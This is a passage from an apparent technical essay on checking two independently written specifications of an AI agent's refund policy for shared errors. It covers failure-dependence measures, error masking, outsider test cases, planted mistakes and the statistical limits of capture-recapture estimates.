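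D doesn't mean much without the error rates. Multiplying D by B's error rate gives the share of A's mistakes that B repeats. If B is wrong 1 percent of the time, a D of 20 means B repeats 20 percent of A's mistakes. If B is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the same D means B repeats 2 percent.

Researchers measured D in a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software. They modified early versions of the programs so they could switch individual faults on, then recorded how often the faults in each pair caused failures separately and together. Bishop reports that dependence ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, well beyond what chance would explain.

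Most of the pairs with high values involved faults caused by problems in the requirements. The strongly negative pairs were in similar functions that produced a binary value. One program's function always gave 1 when it failed and the other's always gave 0, so the two could never fail together.

Something similar could happen with specifications. If all of A's mistakes allow refunds the company wants to stop, and all of B's stop refunds it wants to allow, the two can't be wrong about the same refund, so comparing them would reveal every mistake. An organiser could try to approach this by asking A to allow an action when in doubt and B to forbid it. This is untested, would produce more differences to check, and wouldn't help with a mistake that neither author doubts.

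### Differences hidden under one verdict

Some pairs of faults in the follow-up had almost the same high value of D, although they had little in common and failed at different rates. The researchers traced this to error masking, in which a mistake in one condition is hidden whenever another condition already decides the result. D then depends on how rarely the other conditions leave the result undecided, not on the error rates, which is why unrelated faults had similar values. Bishop also suspects error masking in the anti-missile programs.

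Masking also hides differences from the reviewer. Suppose the agent must consult a manager when the account is under investigation, the order is more than a year old, or the refund is 500 dollars or more, and A types 5,000 instead of 500. A test with a 600-dollar refund on a two-year-old order would miss the mistake, because the order's age already requires consulting a manager. The reviewer should test each condition in situations where the others are false, or compare the conditions separately instead of only the final verdicts.

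Many other operations can mask errors. Bishop mentions "and", maximum, minimum, and any choice between cases. For example, if a specification sets two limits and applies the lower one, a mistake in the higher limit may have no visible effect.

Different mistakes can also cause failures at the same time because they matter only when something changes. In the NASA experiment, faults in the module that detected broken sensors tended to show when a sensor's status changed, even if their causes were different. After a manager withdraws a refund approval, one author might let it stand until the end of that day, and another until the agent next checks. Both specifications would be wrong just after the withdrawal. The reviewer can look for these shared failures by testing cases immediately after an approval, a cancellation or a change of policy.

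### Test situations from an outsider

To find an error that both specifications share, the organiser needs information that didn't come from the authors. A simple source is someone who has seen neither the vocabulary nor the specifications, such as an employee who handles complaints. This person describes situations in everyday words, and the company decides what the agent should do in each. If the specifications agree with each other but not with the company, the organiser has found an error they share. If the vocabulary can't describe a situation, it may lack a term.

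How the outsider chooses the situations determines what the organiser can learn from them. Littlewood and colleagues explain that tests can predict how often a program will fail only if they are statistically representative of its use. The organiser could therefore use a random sample of past refunds to estimate how often both specifications are wrong about ordinary refunds. Awkward cases, such as a customer with two accounts, will probably expose more errors, but the organiser can't estimate that rate from them.

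Random samples have to be large to reveal rare errors. If both specifications are wrong in 60 of 10,000 situations, a random sample of 200 has a 30 percent chance of including none of those 60. If a random sample of 300 reveals no such errors, the organiser can be 95 percent confident only that both specifications are wrong in less than about 1 percent of situations.

The same test gives a rough value of D. Nogueira and colleagues calculate the number of shared failures expected by chance as *FA* × *FB*/*T*, where *FA* and *FB* are the failures of each program and *T* is the number of tests. If A is wrong in 10 of 200 situations and B in 8, we would expect 0.4 shared errors by chance. Six shared errors would give a D of 6/0.4, or 15. They analysed ordinary and unusual tests separately so that hard cases would not dominate the result. An organiser could do the same.

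The company's answers may also be wrong. In the follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software, the comparison revealed a shared fault in the original programs, which the researchers had considered "perfect". An incorrect acceptance test had caused the fault. Someone who didn't write the refund instruction should therefore decide at least some of the right answers.

### Planted mistakes

The organiser can also put known mistakes into the instruction or the glossary and see whether the authors notice. For example, they could change a threshold from 500 to 5,000 dollars, define "approved" as a click by any employee, or leave "order number" out of the glossary. Leaving out a term directly tests the main danger of a shared vocabulary, because an author has to notice that something is missing.

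If an author questions a planted mistake, the coordinator learns of it before the comparison. If one author silently corrects it and the other doesn't, the specifications differ. If neither notices it, both specifications contain it. If six of ten planted mistakes go unnoticed by both authors, the estimated rate for such mistakes is 60 percent, but with only ten, the true rate could plausibly be from about 26 to 88 percent.

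Planting mistakes in the instruction doesn't show how many real ones it contains. The result also applies only to mistakes like the planted ones, and a changed number may be easier to spot than a requirement that nobody thought of. The organiser should keep a list of the planted mistakes and remove them from every document afterwards. Planting them in a short trial may be safer, because an author can build several rules on a false definition.

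### A third specification for some of the rules

A third author can write a random sample of the rules without seeing the vocabulary. If the third specification differs from the other two where they agree, the reviewer sorts the difference in the usual way, as an error the other two share, a mistake by the third author, or an artifact of translating the third author's terms.

Suppose the full specification has 60 rules, and the third author's version of ten of them reveals four shared errors. This suggests about 24 shared errors in all 60 rules. The real number is probably higher, since the third author reads the same instruction and may repeat some of the mistakes. For example, the wrong threshold in the instruction would appear in all three specifications.

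The errors may also show whether the vocabulary caused them. If most involve things that the glossary has no term for, or only a misleading one, the other 50 rules probably have the same problem. If most involve terms that all three authors understood in the same way, replacing the glossary is unlikely to help.

### Why overlapping finds are misleading

Two reviewers could search the agreed text separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many errors they both missed, which might seem to avoid this extra work. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

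Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture*, give the usual formula for two lists, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. If *n*1 items are on the first list, *n*2 are on the second, and *m* are on both, the estimated total is *n*1 × *n*2/*m*. For example, if two reviewers each find 30 mistakes and 15 are on both lists, the estimate is 30 × 30/15 = 60. The reasoning is that the second reviewer found half of the mistakes the first one found, so they probably found half of all the mistakes.

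The formula assumes the two lists are independent. According to Chatterjee and Bhuyan, this assumption often fails in public health because items on one list are more likely to be on the other, which makes the estimate too low. For example, people who test positive for hepatitis A are more likely to go to hospital, so test records and hospital records overlap more than they would by chance.

Errors in a text vary in difficulty, which has the same effect. Suppose the agreed text contains 60 mistakes. Each reviewer finds each of 30 easy ones with probability 0.9 and each of 30 hard ones with probability 0.1:

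- Each reviewer finds 30 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 30 mistakes on average.
- Both find 30 × 0.9² + 30 × 0.1² = 24.6 of them.
- The estimated total is 30 × 30/24.6, or about 36.6.
- Together the reviewers have found 30 + 30 − 24.6 = 35.4 different mistakes.

The organiser would conclude that about one mistake is left, when nearly 25 remain. On average, the formula gives roughly the true number divided by the dependency factor for the reviewers' finds, which is 1.64 here.

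Studies of software inspections report the same bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also reports underestimation and corrects for it with a factor based on experience. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (Chun, 2006) uses the correlations among several inspectors and reports better results than traditional methods in a numerical analysis.

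These corrections may help when some errors are harder to find than others, but they can't count errors that no reviewer can find. If the glossary leads every reviewer to overlook split refunds, that mistake is on nobody's list and doesn't affect the overlap.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, explain that the lists cannot determine the total without further assumptions. They suggest assuming only limits on the dependence between the lists, which gives a range instead of a single number. For two lists, the number of missed items is the number only the first reviewer found times the number only the second found, divided by the number both found, and multiplied by the odds ratio, a measure of dependence that is 1 for independent lists.

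In the example, the estimated number of remaining mistakes is the odds ratio multiplied by about 1.2 (5.4 × 5.4/24.6). If the organiser believes that the odds ratio lies between 1 and 5, the estimate ranges from 1.2 to 5.9 mistakes. For that range to include the true number, the organiser would have to allow an odds ratio of about 21, and nothing in the two lists shows that this is necessary. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) reports a milder case, in which an estimate of casualties hardly changed when the researchers assumed a little positive dependence but rose when they assumed more.

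The formula is even less useful for the two specifications themselves. Comparing them reveals mistakes that only one author made, but not the overlap, which is the set of mistakes both authors made and the organiser wants to count.

### Warning signs

Some signs suggest that the authors share too much:

- The specifications agree even where the instruction clearly leaves a choice open.
- Both contain the same unusual assumption or exception, and it isn't in the instruction.
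- Neither author objected to a term or asked for a new one.
- Neither author noticed a term that the organiser had deliberately left out.
- The outsider describes several situations that the vocabulary can't express.

Few differences are a weaker sign, since they could also mean that the instruction is clear and both authors did good work. Testing both specifications on the outsider's situations can help tell these cases apart. If the specifications agree on nearly everything but both get many of those situations wrong, they probably share a blind spot.

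Other signs suggest that the authors share too little:

- The authors give the same verdict in most of the situations where the formal results differ.
- A few terms account for most of the differences.
- Correcting one bridge definition keeps producing new differences elsewhere.
- The specifications make different kinds of statement, such as rules for each refund and conditions on the accounts at the end of the day.
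- The reviewer runs out of time before reaching many real disagreements.

The reviewer can easily track the share of artifacts while working. If 16 of the first 20 randomly picked differences are artifacts, the reviewer should stop checking differences one by one and look for the definitions that produce them.
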